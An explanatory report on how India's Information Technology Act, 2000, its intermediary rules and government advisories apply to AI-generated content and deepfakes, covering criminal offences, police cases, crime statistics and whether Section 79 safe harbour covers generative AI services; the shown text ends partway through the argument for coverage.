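# India's Information Technology Act, 2000 and its application to AI and deepfakes

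## What the IT Act is and how the ministry came to apply it to AI

India has no statute on artificial intelligence. As of December 2026, the government deals with AI-generated content mainly through the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which Parliament passed before social media existed, and the rules that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) makes under it. In July 2026, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said that existing laws had dealt with the first problems AI raised, but that India might need a dedicated law as the risks evolve (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

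Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, using patterns learned from existing material. A deepfake is fabricated or altered audio, images or video that realistically show a person or event. Inc42's *Rashmika Mandanna's Fake Video* (2023) describes the typical case, in which someone uses AI to replace one person's face and voice with another's. The Act contains neither term, but Section 2(1)(w) defines an "intermediary" as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or who provides any service with respect to that record. The definition's examples include telecom companies, web hosts, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. Section 79 exempts an intermediary from liability for information that third parties put on its service, provided it meets certain conditions. Lawyers call this exemption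 "safe harbour". One of the conditions is "due diligence", a set of duties that the ministry spells out in rules.

### A law for electronic commerce

The Act began as a commercial measure. Its long title, reproduced in India Code's *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000), refers to legal recognition for transactions by "electronic data interchange" and to electronic filing with government agencies. The preamble cites a model law on electronic commerce that the United Nations General Assembly had commended to its members in 1997. Indian law at the time was written for paper documents. If a statute required a signature or a notice in writing, it was unclear whether an electronic file would qualify. Under the Act, a file satisfies a requirement of writing if people can still open and use it later, and a digital signature can replace a handwritten one. Several chapters deal with Certifying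 Authorities, the licensed bodies that issue the certificates behind digital signatures. The Act received the President's assent on 9 June 2000 and came into force on 17 October.

*The Information Technology (Amendment) Act, 2008* (Gazette of India, 2009) added most of the provisions that matter for deepfakes. It received assent only in February 2009 and took effect that October. It rewrote Sections 66 and 67 and added new offences around them, including identity theft, cheating by personation, violation of privacy and the publication of sexually explicit material. It also replaced the old chapter on intermediaries with the present Section 79 and gave "intermediary" its present definition. The government now uses these provisions against AI-generated content, though they are much older than generative AI.

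Section 66A, one of the 2008 offences, punished "grossly offensive" messages until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2015 as an unconstitutional limit on speech. Parliament removed it from the text only with the Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2023. MeitY (2023) issued the notification that brought that law's changes to the IT Act into force, and Taxmann, a legal publisher, dates the omission of Section 66A to 30 November 2023. At least one consolidated text of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000) still prints Section 66A as current law. Readers can't currently check it against India Code, the government's database of statutes, which shows only a notice that the Act is "under updation".

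### Two ways to reach a deepfake

The Act can be used against a deepfake in two ways. Police can prosecute the person who made or shared it, mostly under the offences added in 2008. The government or the victim can also try to hold the platform responsible for carrying it.

The platform route is indirect because Section 79 creates no offence. It shields an intermediary from liability "notwithstanding anything contained in any law for the time being in force". If a platform loses that shield, a prosecutor or claimant must still show that it committed a wrong under another provision, such as defamation or obscenity. But the platform loses its easiest defence for every item of content at issue in the case. This is a serious threat to a company that hosts millions of posts a day, and the ministry has made it in nearly every letter it has written about deepfakes. Threatening platforms is also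 practical because they are easier to reach than the people who make deepfakes. The Act applies to offences committed outside India, but a deepfake's maker may be anonymous or hard to extradite, while the large platforms are few and easy to find.

The ministry has a stronger power over platforms under Section 69A, which lets the central government order an intermediary to block content and carries up to seven years in prison for refusal. But the government can issue such an order only on grounds of sovereignty, defence, security, foreign relations, public order, or incitement to serious offences connected with these. Those grounds could cover a forged video of a politician calling for riots, but it would be hard to apply them to a fake nude of a student, which helps explain why the ministry has relied on safe harbour instead.

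### The Act, the rules and the advisories

Three ranks of instrument are in play, and much of the argument about AI in India concerns what the ministry may do with each.

The Act ranks highest, and only Parliament can amend it. In November 2026, the ministry floated the idea of withdrawing safe harbour from platforms that use algorithms to rank or recommend content. Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech* pointed out that this change would need Parliament's approval.

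Rules supply the details of how the Act is carried out. PRS Legislative Research's *Regarding IT Rules* gives the usual reason for having them, which is that if every detail were in the Act, every change would take an amendment and a good deal of parliamentary time. Section 87 allows the central government to make rules "to carry out the provisions of this Act" (Indian Kanoon, *Section 87 in The Information Technology Act, 2000*, 2000). Under that wording, a rule may fill in what the Act requires, but a court can strike it down if it creates a duty that has no basis in the Act. Rules must also be laid before Parliament for thirty days while it sits, which SFLC.in, a digital rights group, describes as a way to ensure legislative oversight.

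The ministry first used this power to make rules for intermediaries in 2011. On 25 February 2021, it replaced them with the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021 (the IT Rules), as PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* recounts. Rule 3(1)(b) requires platforms to tell users what they may not post and to make reasonable efforts to stop them posting it. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the Rules loses the protection of Section 79(1).

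An advisory is a letter in which MeitY tells intermediaries how it interprets their duties. The ministry does not lay it before Parliament and need not consult anyone or publish it. Section 70B of the Act mentions advisories, but those come from India's computer emergency response team and concern information security.

*India's foray into regulating AI*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, takes the view, common among lawyers, that the ministry's advisories are not binding rules but do show how the government is thinking. The government has sounded much firmer. In an answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 2 February 2024, it said that an intermediary that failed to observe the due diligence described in the latest advisory would "automatically" lose the Section 79 exemption.

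These positions are closer than they look. By the government's own account, a platform loses its safe harbour by breaching the IT Rules. If an advisory repeats a rule, a platform that ignores it can lose safe harbour for breaking that rule. If an advisory asks for something new, the ministry has only the advisory itself to rely on. "Automatically" is also an overstatement, since a court decides in a dispute whether a platform has kept its safe harbour. It is therefore useful to check which rule, if any, supports each demand in an advisory.

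### The deepfake advisories of 2023

In early November 2023 a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna went viral, and the Bollywood star Amitabh Bachchan was among those who called for legal action. On 7 November MeitY wrote to the largest social platforms, which the Rules call "significant social media intermediaries". According to the official summary in FinTech BizNews' *Govt's advisory to social media intermediaries to remove deepfakes* (2023), platforms should make reasonable efforts to identify misinformation and deepfakes, act within the Rules' time limits, and remove reported content within 36 hours. Nagaland Tribune's *Centre issues advisory to social media companies to identify misinformation and deepfakes* (2023) reported that the ministry cited Rule 7 and the loss of Section 79(1) protection.

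Accounts of this advisory differ on the deadline. Film Information's *Govt. Orders Removal of Deepfakes Within 24 Hours of Complaint* (2023) gives 24 hours, and adds that the ministry reminded platforms of Section 66D, the offence of cheating by personation. At the time, the Rules allowed 36 hours for an order from a court or the government and 24 hours for a complaint from the person impersonated, so each report may have cited only one of the two limits.

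On 26 December the ministry wrote again, this time to intermediaries generally. It did not release the full letter, and JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) noted that the deepfake regulations IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had promised in November had not appeared even as a draft. On 9 February 2024 the government gave the Rajya Sabha a list of the letter's requirements. Intermediaries had to tell users about prohibited content when they first registered, let users and victims report violations easily, including from inside the app, and comply with the Grievance Appellate Committee, which hears users' appeals against platforms' decisions. The advisory was based throughout on Rule 3(1)(b), which covers eleven kinds of harmful content, including misinformation and impersonation by deepfake, according to the official explanation in Vikaspedia's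 *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules* (2023).

Nearly all of this was already in the Rules. The exception was a request for extra measures against advertisements for illegal loan and betting apps. The list cites no rule for this request and uses "should" for what intermediaries are to do, while the neighbouring items use "must".

### The permission requirement of March 2024

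MeitY issued another advisory on 1 March 2024, shortly before a general election and, according to Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's new AI advisory* (2024), after Google's Gemini chatbot had given a controversial answer to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The ministry presented it as a continuation of the December advisory and again invoked due diligence under the IT Rules. But it now told platforms that making "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models available to Indian users "must be done so with explicit permission of the Government of India", as quoted in LatestLY's *Seek nod before launching AI models in India*.

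Platforms also had to label such models as fallible, and the ministry suggested a pop-up through which users would accept that the output might be wrong. They had to embed hidden identifying information (metadata) in AI-generated content so that investigators could trace it, and make sure their AI tools permitted no bias, discrimination or threat to the integrity of elections.

The permission requirement drew most of the criticism. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India*, by the law firm Khaitan & Co, observed that neither the Act nor the Rules defined an untested or unreliable AI tool. Every generative model makes mistakes, and developers keep testing models after release, so on a literal reading every model needed permission.

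The requirement also had no visible basis in the Act. Parliament wrote a licensing system into the Act for Certifying Authorities, with sections on who may apply, how the Controller grants or rejects an application, renewal, suspension and notice of suspension. The Act has nothing similar for AI models. Rule 3(1)(b) imposes a duty to make reasonable efforts against unlawful content, which can perhaps extend to labels and warnings, but it is hard to see how it covers government approval before launch.

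The ministry withdrew the advisory two weeks later. Its replacement, dated 15 March 2024, went to eight significant social media intermediaries, according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). It dropped the permission requirement but kept the labels for unreliable models and the emphasis on labelling content that people could misuse as deepfakes. Under the other changes described in Saraf and Partners' *Advisory on AI usage by platforms and intermediaries*, platforms could warn users by means other than a pop-up, but they now had to guard against content that was unlawful under other statutes as well as under the IT Rules. They had to comply at once. The ministry said it was writing because platforms were often negligent about due diligence, as Daily Excelsior's *Govt removes permit requirement for untested AI models; calls for labelling content* (2024) reported.

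Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the reversal as a sign of the government's agility. A less flattering explanation is that a ministry can issue a letter without the work a rule requires, and can drop it just as easily. The ideas that survived, labels and traceable metadata, gained firm legal force only when the ministry wrote them into the IT Rules in February 2026.

### An attempt to make advisories binding

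MeitY has since tried to settle the status of its advisories. Its *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026), a notice of 30 March 2026, proposed a new Rule 3(4) that would require intermediaries to comply with the ministry's clarifications, advisories, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their due diligence under Section 79. Until then, as ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explained, no rule made safe harbour depend on following advisories, and platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. The proposal suggests that the earlier advisories were not binding, although the ministry's tone had implied that they were.

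Under the draft, a direction would have to be in writing, state its legal basis and scope, and be consistent with the Act (Khaitan & Co, 2026). The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights organisation, argued in a post quoted by ThePrint that such instruments have no basis in the Act's rule-making powers and give the ministry "uncanalised power". SFLC.in objected that Parliament would never see them. Both objections have force, and the draft's limits only partly answer them. A platform that thought a direction went beyond the Act would have to challenge it in court, or disobey and risk losing its safe harbour if it was wrong. If Rule 3(4) had been in place in March 2024, few companies would have wanted to test the permission requirement that way.

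The rule was still a proposal on 22 August 2026, when an official said the ministry might notify it separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry has meanwhile continued to send letters. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), from 2 December, reports an advisory that calls on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users they affect. The advisory does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A.

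### The case for an old Act

MeitY says it relies on the IT Act because the Act is technology-neutral, meaning that it applies to unlawful content or conduct whether someone produced the content with a camera, editing software or an AI model.

The Act's wording supports this. An "electronic record" includes any image or sound stored, received or sent in electronic form. Section 66D covers cheating by personation through "any communication device or computer resource", so it applies to a fraudster who clones a relative's voice to ask for money just as it does to one who imitates the voice over the telephone. Some sections fit AI less well, such as Section 66E on privacy, which seems to have been written with hidden cameras in mind.

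The roles that the Act assigns are harder to apply to AI. It defines an "originator" as a person who sends, generates, stores or transmits an electronic message, and it expressly excludes intermediaries. In 2000 the distinction was easy to apply, because a customer wrote an email and a network company carried it. With a generative AI service, the company's model produces a picture from the user's sentence, and the Act has no separate category for such a company. The government told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that whether an AI service is an intermediary depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, as ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That test is also technology-neutral, and it leaves each company to argue whether its service is an intermediary.

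## The offences used against people who make or share deepfakes

Police usually bring deepfake charges under one or more of six sections of the IT Act. All six took their present form in the 2008 amendment, so prosecutors have to fit the facts to wording about passwords, private photographs and obscene publications. The table gives the maximum penalties (a lakh is 100,000).

| Section | Offence | First conviction | Later convictions | Bail as of right |
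|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66C | Identity theft | 3 years and ₹1 lakh | Same | Yes |
| 66D | Cheating by personation | 3 years and ₹1 lakh | Same | Yes |
| 66E | Violation of privacy | 3 years or ₹2 lakh, or both | Same | Yes |
| 67 | Obscene material | 3 years and ₹5 lakh | 5 years and ₹10 lakh | Yes, on a first offence |
| 67A | Sexually explicit acts | 5 years and ₹10 lakh | 7 years and ₹10 lakh | No |
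| 67B | Sexual material depicting children | 5 years and ₹10 lakh | 7 years and ₹10 lakh | No |

The last column is based on Section 77B, which makes an offence bailable if its maximum prison term is three years. Police may arrest without a warrant for any of the six offences.

### Identity theft: Section 66C

For a conviction under section 66C, the prosecution must prove that the accused "fraudulently or dishonestly" used another person's "electronic signature, password or any other unique identification feature".

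It is disputed whether a face or a voice is a "unique identification feature". The government assumes it can be. In a reply to Parliament reported in Digital Terminal's *India's Cyber Defences Ready to Counter Deepfakes and Digital Threats*, it listed identity theft among the offences that address deepfakes. ApniLaw, a legal information site, reads the phrase as including biometric data. This is a natural reading, since a face belongs to one person and people already use their faces to unlock their phones.

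The contrary argument is that section 66C covers only credentials, the things people use to prove to a computer who they are. The section's two examples, a signature and a password, are both credentials, and courts often read a general phrase in the light of the specific items before it. *Section 66C* (Ahuja, 2026), an advocate's blog post, gives a list that mostly fits this view: passwords, one-time codes, digital signatures and bank logins. On this reading, the section would cover a cloned voice that gets past a bank's voice check but not the same voice in a prank video.

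Police have long preferred the wider reading. In 2017, officers in Pune applied Section 66C to a fake social media profile of a state minister, according to itlaw.in. But a police charge shows only that an investigator thought the reading was arguable, and the narrower reading fits the section's wording better.

Intention may be the harder element to prove. In Indian criminal law, "dishonestly" means intending a wrongful gain or loss of property. "Fraudulently" is wider. The Supreme Court held in *Dr Vimla v. Delhi Administration* (1962) that it requires deceit and an injury to the person deceived, which may be to mind or reputation. Someone who makes a deepfake for attention or revenge may have neither intention, even if the video does great harm.

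### Cheating by personation: Section 66D

Section 66D applies to a person who "cheats by personation" using a communication device or computer resource. The definition of cheating comes from the general criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS), which replaced the Indian Penal Code in July 2024. The accused must deceive someone and thereby either fraudulently or dishonestly induce them to part with property, or intentionally induce them to act in a way that harms, or is likely to harm, their body, mind, reputation or property. Personation means that the accused did this by pretending to be someone else or by passing one person off as another.

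On a strict reading, viewers who simply watch a fake video and believe it have not been cheated, so there is no offence, because they have neither handed anything over nor acted to their own harm. A more generous reading relies on the second kind of inducement, where someone is led to act in a way likely to harm them, even if no money changes hands. This would cover a fake account in a friend's name that persuades someone to send intimate photographs.

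On either reading, impersonation alone is not an offence under Section 66D, although the government's reply described the section simply as covering "impersonation". The harm must also fall on the person deceived, so harm to an actor whose face appears in a fake video does not count, because the actor knows the video is fake. If a scam fails because nobody believes it, the prosecution can still charge an attempt under Section 84C, which carries up to half the maximum prison term for the completed offence.

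### Violation of privacy: Section 66E

Section 66E requires the prosecution to prove that the accused intentionally or knowingly captured, published or transmitted an image of a person's "private area" without consent and in circumstances violating that person's privacy. The Act defines the private area as the naked or underwear-clad genitals, pubic area, buttocks or female breast. Circumstances violate privacy if a person in them can reasonably expect to undress unseen or to keep that part of their body out of public view.

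Suppose someone uses an app to put a woman's face on a naked body. A defence lawyer would say the picture shows no private area of hers, because the body is another woman's or was generated by a model. The prosecution would answer that the section punishes publishing separately from capturing, so it does not matter that no camera was involved. It would add that viewers take the body to be hers, and that she had every reason to expect the public would not see her naked.

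The defence probably has the stronger argument, since the section refers to the private area "of any person" and the body in the picture is not the complainant's. The Lok Sabha Committee on the Empowerment of Women's *Cyber Crimes and Cyber Safety of Women* (2026) summarises the IT Rules, which slightly support this reading. The rule on victims' complaints covers content that exposes a person's private area and mentions "artificially morphed images" separately, which suggests they are different. But morphed images need not be nude, and a rule made in 2021 cannot settle what Parliament meant in 2008.

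### Obscene and sexually explicit material: Sections 67, 67A and 67B

Section 67 punishes publishing or transmitting electronic material that is lascivious, appeals to prurient interest, or tends to deprave and corrupt its likely audience. Section 67A carries a heavier penalty for material containing a "sexually explicit act or conduct". Under either section, the prosecution must prove that the material fits the description and that the accused published or transmitted it, or caused someone else to. It does not have to prove whose body is shown or that the scene took place, so both sections can apply to pornographic deepfakes as well as filmed pornography.

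Sections 67 and 67A do not cover every sexual deepfake. The Supreme Court held in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014) that nudity alone is not obscene, so a fake picture of someone in a bikini may fall outside Section 67. Neither section punishes a person who makes a sexual deepfake and keeps it. Both treat the offence as one against public morals and disregard consent, so a woman who posts explicit pictures of herself is exposed to the same charge as a man who posts fake ones of her.

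Section 67B goes further where the material depicts a child (anyone under 18). It covers people who create, collect, browse or download such material as well as those who publish it, and its reference to creating "digital images" fits AI-generated images well. According to the Lok Sabha committee, the Supreme Court confirmed in September 2024 that possessing or viewing such material can be an offence under this section even without any intention to distribute it.

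### Three deepfakes tested against the sections

The first example is an advertisement in which the cloned voice of a well-known businessman recommends a fraudulent investment scheme. Once a viewer believes the voice and pays, the case meets every element of Section 66D. Section 66C arguably applies too, because the intention is plainly dishonest and the only doubt is whether a voice is an identification feature. Sections 66E and 67 do not apply. The difficulty is more likely to be evidence. MeitY said in a status report to the Delhi High Court, described by ThePrint, that fake audio was hard to detect. The businessman can separately ask a civil court to protect his personality rights, which rest on other law.

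Sections 67 and 67A apply fairly clearly to a man who posts a fabricated sex video of a former partner. Section 66E applies only if it covers fabricated bodies, which is disputed. Section 66C applies only if her face counts as a "unique identification feature" and revenge counts as a fraudulent or dishonest purpose, and both points are uncertain. Section 66D, which covers cheating by personation, does not apply if people merely watch the video. But it may apply if he sells subscriptions by pretending to be her, because he has then tricked the subscribers into paying.

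The IT Act's offences largely fail to cover a fake clip, with no nudity and no request for money, in which a chief minister appears to confess to rigging an election. Sections 67 and 66E are irrelevant. Even if a face or voice counts under Section 66C, the maker wanted political damage, not property. A prosecutor could argue that deceiving the public was "fraudulent", but the injury falls mainly on the minister, whom nobody deceived. Section 66D fails for a similar reason. The clip may change voters' minds, but it is hard to call that harm to their own body, mind, reputation or property.

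Police therefore turn to the BNS. Lokmat Times reported that the government, in its reply to Parliament, cited Section 353 on misinformation and Section 111 on organised cybercrime. Section 353 covers false information likely to cause public alarm leading to disorder, or to stir up one group against another. Police can add Section 196 if a clip promotes enmity between communities, Section 336(4) for forgery meant to harm a reputation, and Section 356 for defamation.

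Each of these offences has limits. An offence that depends on causing alarm may not cover an embarrassing lie about a politician. Forgery involves passing off a record as made by someone who did not make it, but a fake recording of a speech is not obviously being passed off as a recording the speaker made. Defamation is the closest match, but the person defamed must normally complain to a magistrate.

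### Three cases

Delhi Police registered a case over the Rashmika Mandanna deepfake on 10 November 2023, The Tribune reported, under Sections 66C and 66E of the IT Act and the old Penal Code's provisions on forgery and forgery to harm reputation. On 20 January 2024 they arrested a young engineering graduate from Andhra Pradesh. Police said he ran a fan page for the actor and made the video to gain followers.

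Both IT Act charges look weak on these facts. Dishonesty would be difficult to prove because followers, although they can be worth money, are not obviously property. The privacy charge is odder, because even a court that applied Section 66E to fabricated bodies would have to find a "private area" in the picture. Madhyamam's *Man behind Rashmika Mandanna's deepfake video arrested* describes the video as showing Mandanna's face on a British-Indian influencer in a black workout dress.

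The Assam case concerned Babydoll Archi, an invented Instagram personality with 1.4 million followers and the face of a real woman. The woman, a homemaker, had no social media presence and learned of the account only after the press began profiling it, according to the BBC's *Deepfake deception*. Police arrested her former boyfriend on 12 July 2025 and said he had begun with altered versions of her private photographs, moved on to AI tools, and earned about ₹10 lakh from subscriptions.

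ETV Bharat reported that police at first registered the case only under the BNS, using sections including those on obscenity, sexual harassment, intimidation, forgery and defamation. They later added the IT Act offences of identity theft, violation of privacy and transmitting sexually explicit material, according to Pulitzer Center's *Desi Faces, Foreign Servers* (2026), an investigation by the news outlet Decode and the research group Tattle. The accused got bail on 11 September 2025 because the police had not filed a charge sheet within the sixty-day legal limit. In June 2026 the forensic report was still pending and the trial had not begun.

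In the third case, which is political, police in Muzaffarpur, Bihar, arrested a man for making and circulating AI-generated video and audio of the Prime Minister and the President, according to OECD's *Man Arrested in Bihar for Circulating AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of National Leaders* (2026). According to the summary, which mentions no specific charges, the material was meant to mislead the public, undermine trust in constitutional offices and threaten social harmony. None of those aims is an element of the offences in Sections 66C to 67B, though the last is close to the BNS offences on public mischief and enmity.

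The reports describe an arrest in all three cases and a conviction in none.

### Investigation and tracing

Section 78 allows only police officers ranked Inspector or above to investigate IT Act offences. The Home Ministry told the Lok Sabha committee that it had proposed letting Sub-Inspectors investigate too, because cybercrime cases had grown in number and complexity. The BNS has no such restriction, which may be one reason police sometimes start with BNS charges and add the IT Act later.

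Police depend heavily on platforms to find the maker of a deepfake. In the Mandanna case, they examined more than 500 social media accounts, according to Galatta. In Assam, Instagram's records led police to a phone number and an arrest within a day or so. But an officer told Decode that Linktree, which followers used to reach the paid content, had not helped, and that without its help police could not prove the Linktree account belonged to the accused.

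Many foreign companies hand over data only through mutual legal assistance treaties, a government-to-government procedure that the Home Ministry says can take several months. Offenders also use virtual private networks (VPNs) to conceal their location. In smaller cases, police may never get as far as requesting data. Loan-app operators use fake nudes to blackmail borrowers, but an Assam cybercrime officer told Decode that police lacked the resources to pursue a case over a ₹1,500 loan across state lines.

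IANS's *Govt to ensure internet remains free from obscene content, deepfakes* (2026) reported that the government had funded forensic and training laboratories in 33 states and union territories, and that more than 24,600 police, prosecutors and judicial officers had been trained. The Assam delay suggests that forensic work is still a bottleneck in at least some places.

### What the official figures show

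No official figures separate deepfakes from other cybercrime. Decode asked the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the National Crime Records Bureau (NCRB) and the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre for the number of complaints about AI-generated intimate images, and each replied that it had no information. In March 2026 a member of the Lok Sabha asked for the number of cases and convictions over five years, including those for deepfake misuse against women. MeitY's answer, *महिलाओं का ऑनलाइन उत्पीड़न* (2026), gave no numbers and referred the member to the NCRB. The NCRB sorts cases by offence, and a deepfake may fall under several headings.

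*Cybercrime Surges 18% In 2024 As Fraud, Impersonation Cases Rise* (Rizwan, 2026) reports that India registered 101,928 cybercrime cases in 2024 and that fraud was the motive in over 72% of them. Bengaluru recorded 16,657 cases of cheating by personation under Section 66D, many of them presumably ordinary scams that involved no AI. Privacy cases are far rarer. Police filed charge sheets in 964 cases of cheating by personation, 570 of identity theft and only 50 of violation of privacy, according to OpenCity's *Police Disposal of Cyber Crime Cases (Crime Head-wise) in Metropolitan Cities*, which reproduces NCRB data for 2023. Cases involving children mostly concerned sexually explicit material, which accounted for 1,099 of the 1,238 registered under the IT Act in 2024, according to Imphal Times' *Nine out of 10 Cybercrimes against children linked to sexually explicit content*.

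Conviction figures are not specific to deepfakes either. The Quint reported that in Punjab, the conviction rate for all cybercrime in 2024 was 20.8%, and 93.3% of cases were pending in the courts. Figures from one state are a poor basis for estimating a national deepfake conviction rate.

Only 2.43% of complaints to the national cybercrime portal in 2024 became FIRs, the first information reports with which police formally open a case. When a case involves several offences, the NCRB counts only the one with the heaviest punishment, the Mumbai advocate Persis Sidhva told Decode. A sexual deepfake charged alongside a more serious BNS offence is therefore left out of the IT Act figures.

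## Whether Section 79 safe harbour covers generative AI services

When police cannot find the maker of a deepfake, they turn next to the company whose service produced or carried it, and the company's first defence is Section 79. It is unclear whether a company can use that defence when its own software generated the deepfake.

### Six questions under Section 79

The text of *The Information Technology Act, 2000* gives a court six questions to work through:

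1. Is the service an intermediary for the record in dispute? (Section 2(1)(w))
2. Is the information a third party's? (Section 79(1))
3. Does the service only provide access to a communication system? If not, does it avoid initiating the transmission, selecting the receiver, and selecting or modifying the information? (Section 79(2)(a) and (b))
4. Has it observed due diligence? (Section 79(2)(c))
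5. Did it conspire in, abet, aid or induce the unlawful act? (Section 79(3)(a))
6. Did it remove the material quickly once it had "actual knowledge" or official notice? (Section 79(3)(b))

Section 79 offers alternatives for only one of its conditions. Kakkar, Mohan and Devadasan, in *Safe Harbor and Content Moderation Regulation in India*, read it as letting a service either limit itself to providing access or meet all three parts of Section 79(2)(b). An internet provider can rely on the access test, but a chatbot does more than provide access, so it has to pass the three-part test. Every service must also satisfy the remaining conditions, and it loses the exemption if it fails any one condition.

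A service can lose safe harbour without anyone proving an offence, but losing it only removes a defence. Whoever brings the case must still prove a wrong, and Kakkar and colleagues say this includes showing that the intermediary was legally responsible for hosting the content. When they wrote, no Indian court had issued a final ruling holding a platform liable for its users' unlawful content. They add that platforms still have good reason to protect their immunity because Indian law contains so many speech offences.

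The Act defines an intermediary "with respect to any particular electronic records", so a company can be an intermediary for one record and not for another. A social network is clearly an intermediary for a photograph that a user uploads. If the network's chatbot then edits the photograph to undress the person in it, the new picture is a separate record, and the court has to decide again whether the network is an intermediary for it.

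### Actual knowledge and the Sahyog portal

Section 79(3)(b), read literally, could require a platform to act on any complaint that gave it "actual knowledge" of unlawful material. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), which also struck down Section 66A. It held that actual knowledge means knowledge of a court order, because otherwise companies such as Google and Facebook would have to judge which of millions of requests were legitimate. The Court also left in place the duty to act on government notifications, but confined both orders and notifications to the grounds on which the Constitution allows limits on speech, which include public order, decency and defamation.

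A private complaint therefore does not trigger Section 79(3)(b). It can still matter under the due diligence condition, because the IT Rules require platforms to act on victims' complaints about intimate or impersonating images. A platform that waits for a court order in such a case may comply with Section 79(3)(b) but still fail the due diligence condition.

The main dispute now is over government notices. On 31 October 2023, MeitY sent a memorandum to all central ministries and states. In it, MeitY instructed them to issue blocking orders under Section 79(3)(b) and supplied a template, according to Supreme Court Observer. X Corp., formerly Twitter, annexed the memorandum to its petition in *X v. Union of India Writ Petition 7405 of 2025* (2025). Officials now send many Section 79(3)(b) notices through Sahyog, an online portal connecting government agencies and police with platforms.

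X argued that Section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses its immunity and gives no official the power to block anything. It said only Section 69A grants that power, with the safeguards that the Supreme Court relied on in *Shreya Singhal*. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal* summarises X's complaint as being about "a parallel mechanism" for censorship without due process.

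Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. According to SCC Online, he held that Sahyog facilitated notices and was not an instrument of censorship, and he upheld Rule 3(1)(d), which covers removal after a court order or government notice. Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey, in *Due Diligence over Due Process?*, explain that he treated the rule as a due diligence duty. He considered that *Shreya Singhal* dealt with the 2011 rules and did not control the 2021 ones. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not invoke the right to free speech, which belongs to citizens.

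The weakest part of the judgment in *X Corp v Union of India* is its treatment of *Shreya Singhal*. In that case the Supreme Court was interpreting Section 79 itself as well as the rules under it, and Parliament has not changed the relevant words since. SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement* makes a similar criticism. The result matters for deepfakes because a Section 79(3)(b) notice can cover obscenity or defamation, which Section 69A does not reach. Since November 2025, an amendment to the Rules has allowed only senior officials to send these notices and required them to give reasons.

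X appealed, and in March 2026 the High Court asked the government to respond (LiveLaw, *Karnataka High Court Issues Notice To Centre On X Corp's Appeal*, 2026). X told the court it had received 29,118 government requests between January and June 2025 (The South First, *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition*). On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed the appeal and three related cases while it considered a government request to transfer all four to itself (Bar and Bench, *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*). The Bombay High Court adjourned its two cases indefinitely on 11 September (Free Press Journal, *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*).

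The stay halts the hearings but not the Sahyog portal, so the 2025 ruling stands for now. X is also contesting Sahyog in the Gujarat High Court. In August it asked the court to modify a direction to join the portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026).

### How much involvement is too much

Courts have discussed the third question more, though only in cases about music, online shopping and advertising. Lawyers often summarise these cases by saying that "passive" platforms keep safe harbour and "active" ones lose it. Neither word appears in Section 79, and the Delhi High Court has used the distinction inconsistently.

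In *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016), a music company sued MySpace, whose users had uploaded the company's songs. MySpace changed the format of uploads and inserted advertisements. The court held that this did not modify the information, because the process was automated and left the content as the user had supplied it. It also held that general awareness that some users infringe copyright was not actual knowledge of a particular infringement.

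*Amazon v. Amway* (2020) concerned online marketplaces that resold a direct-selling company's products without its consent. A single judge had ruled against the marketplaces, partly because they stored, packed and delivered goods. Two judges reversed that decision on appeal, holding that Section 79 does not distinguish between active and passive intermediaries and that a marketplace does not lose its immunity merely by providing extra services.

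Google let advertisers pay for their advertisements to appear when people searched for a rival's trade mark. In *Google v. DRS Logistics* (2023), the court found that Google took an active part in this use of the marks because it suggested keywords and selected who would see the advertisements. Google could not claim safe harbour if the use turned out to infringe a trade mark.

Two-judge benches decided all three cases, so none overrules another. The cases are easier to reconcile by setting aside the labels and looking at what each service did to the information. Amazon's warehouse workers did not rewrite the seller's listing, and MySpace's software did not compose the song. But Google's system selected the receivers, which Section 79(2)(b) expressly mentions. For a generative AI service, the hardest condition to meet is the next one in that section, that it not select or modify the content.

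### The case for coverage

An AI company would first argue that it meets the definition of an intermediary, which covers anyone who, on another person's behalf, receives, stores or transmits a record or provides "any service with respect to that record". Someone who types a description and receives a picture has, in ordinary language, used a service. The model does nothing until the user asks, and nobody at the company chooses or sees the particular result. *MySpace* supports this argument because the court gave weight to the absence of human control over an automated process.

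The definition of an originator also helps AI companies, because it includes a person who "causes" an electronic message to be generated, which describes a user who writes a prompt. Section 79 defines third-party information as any information that an intermediary deals with "in his capacity as an intermediary", and does not mention who composed it. A company that qualifies as an intermediary can therefore argue that its AI's output is third-party information.

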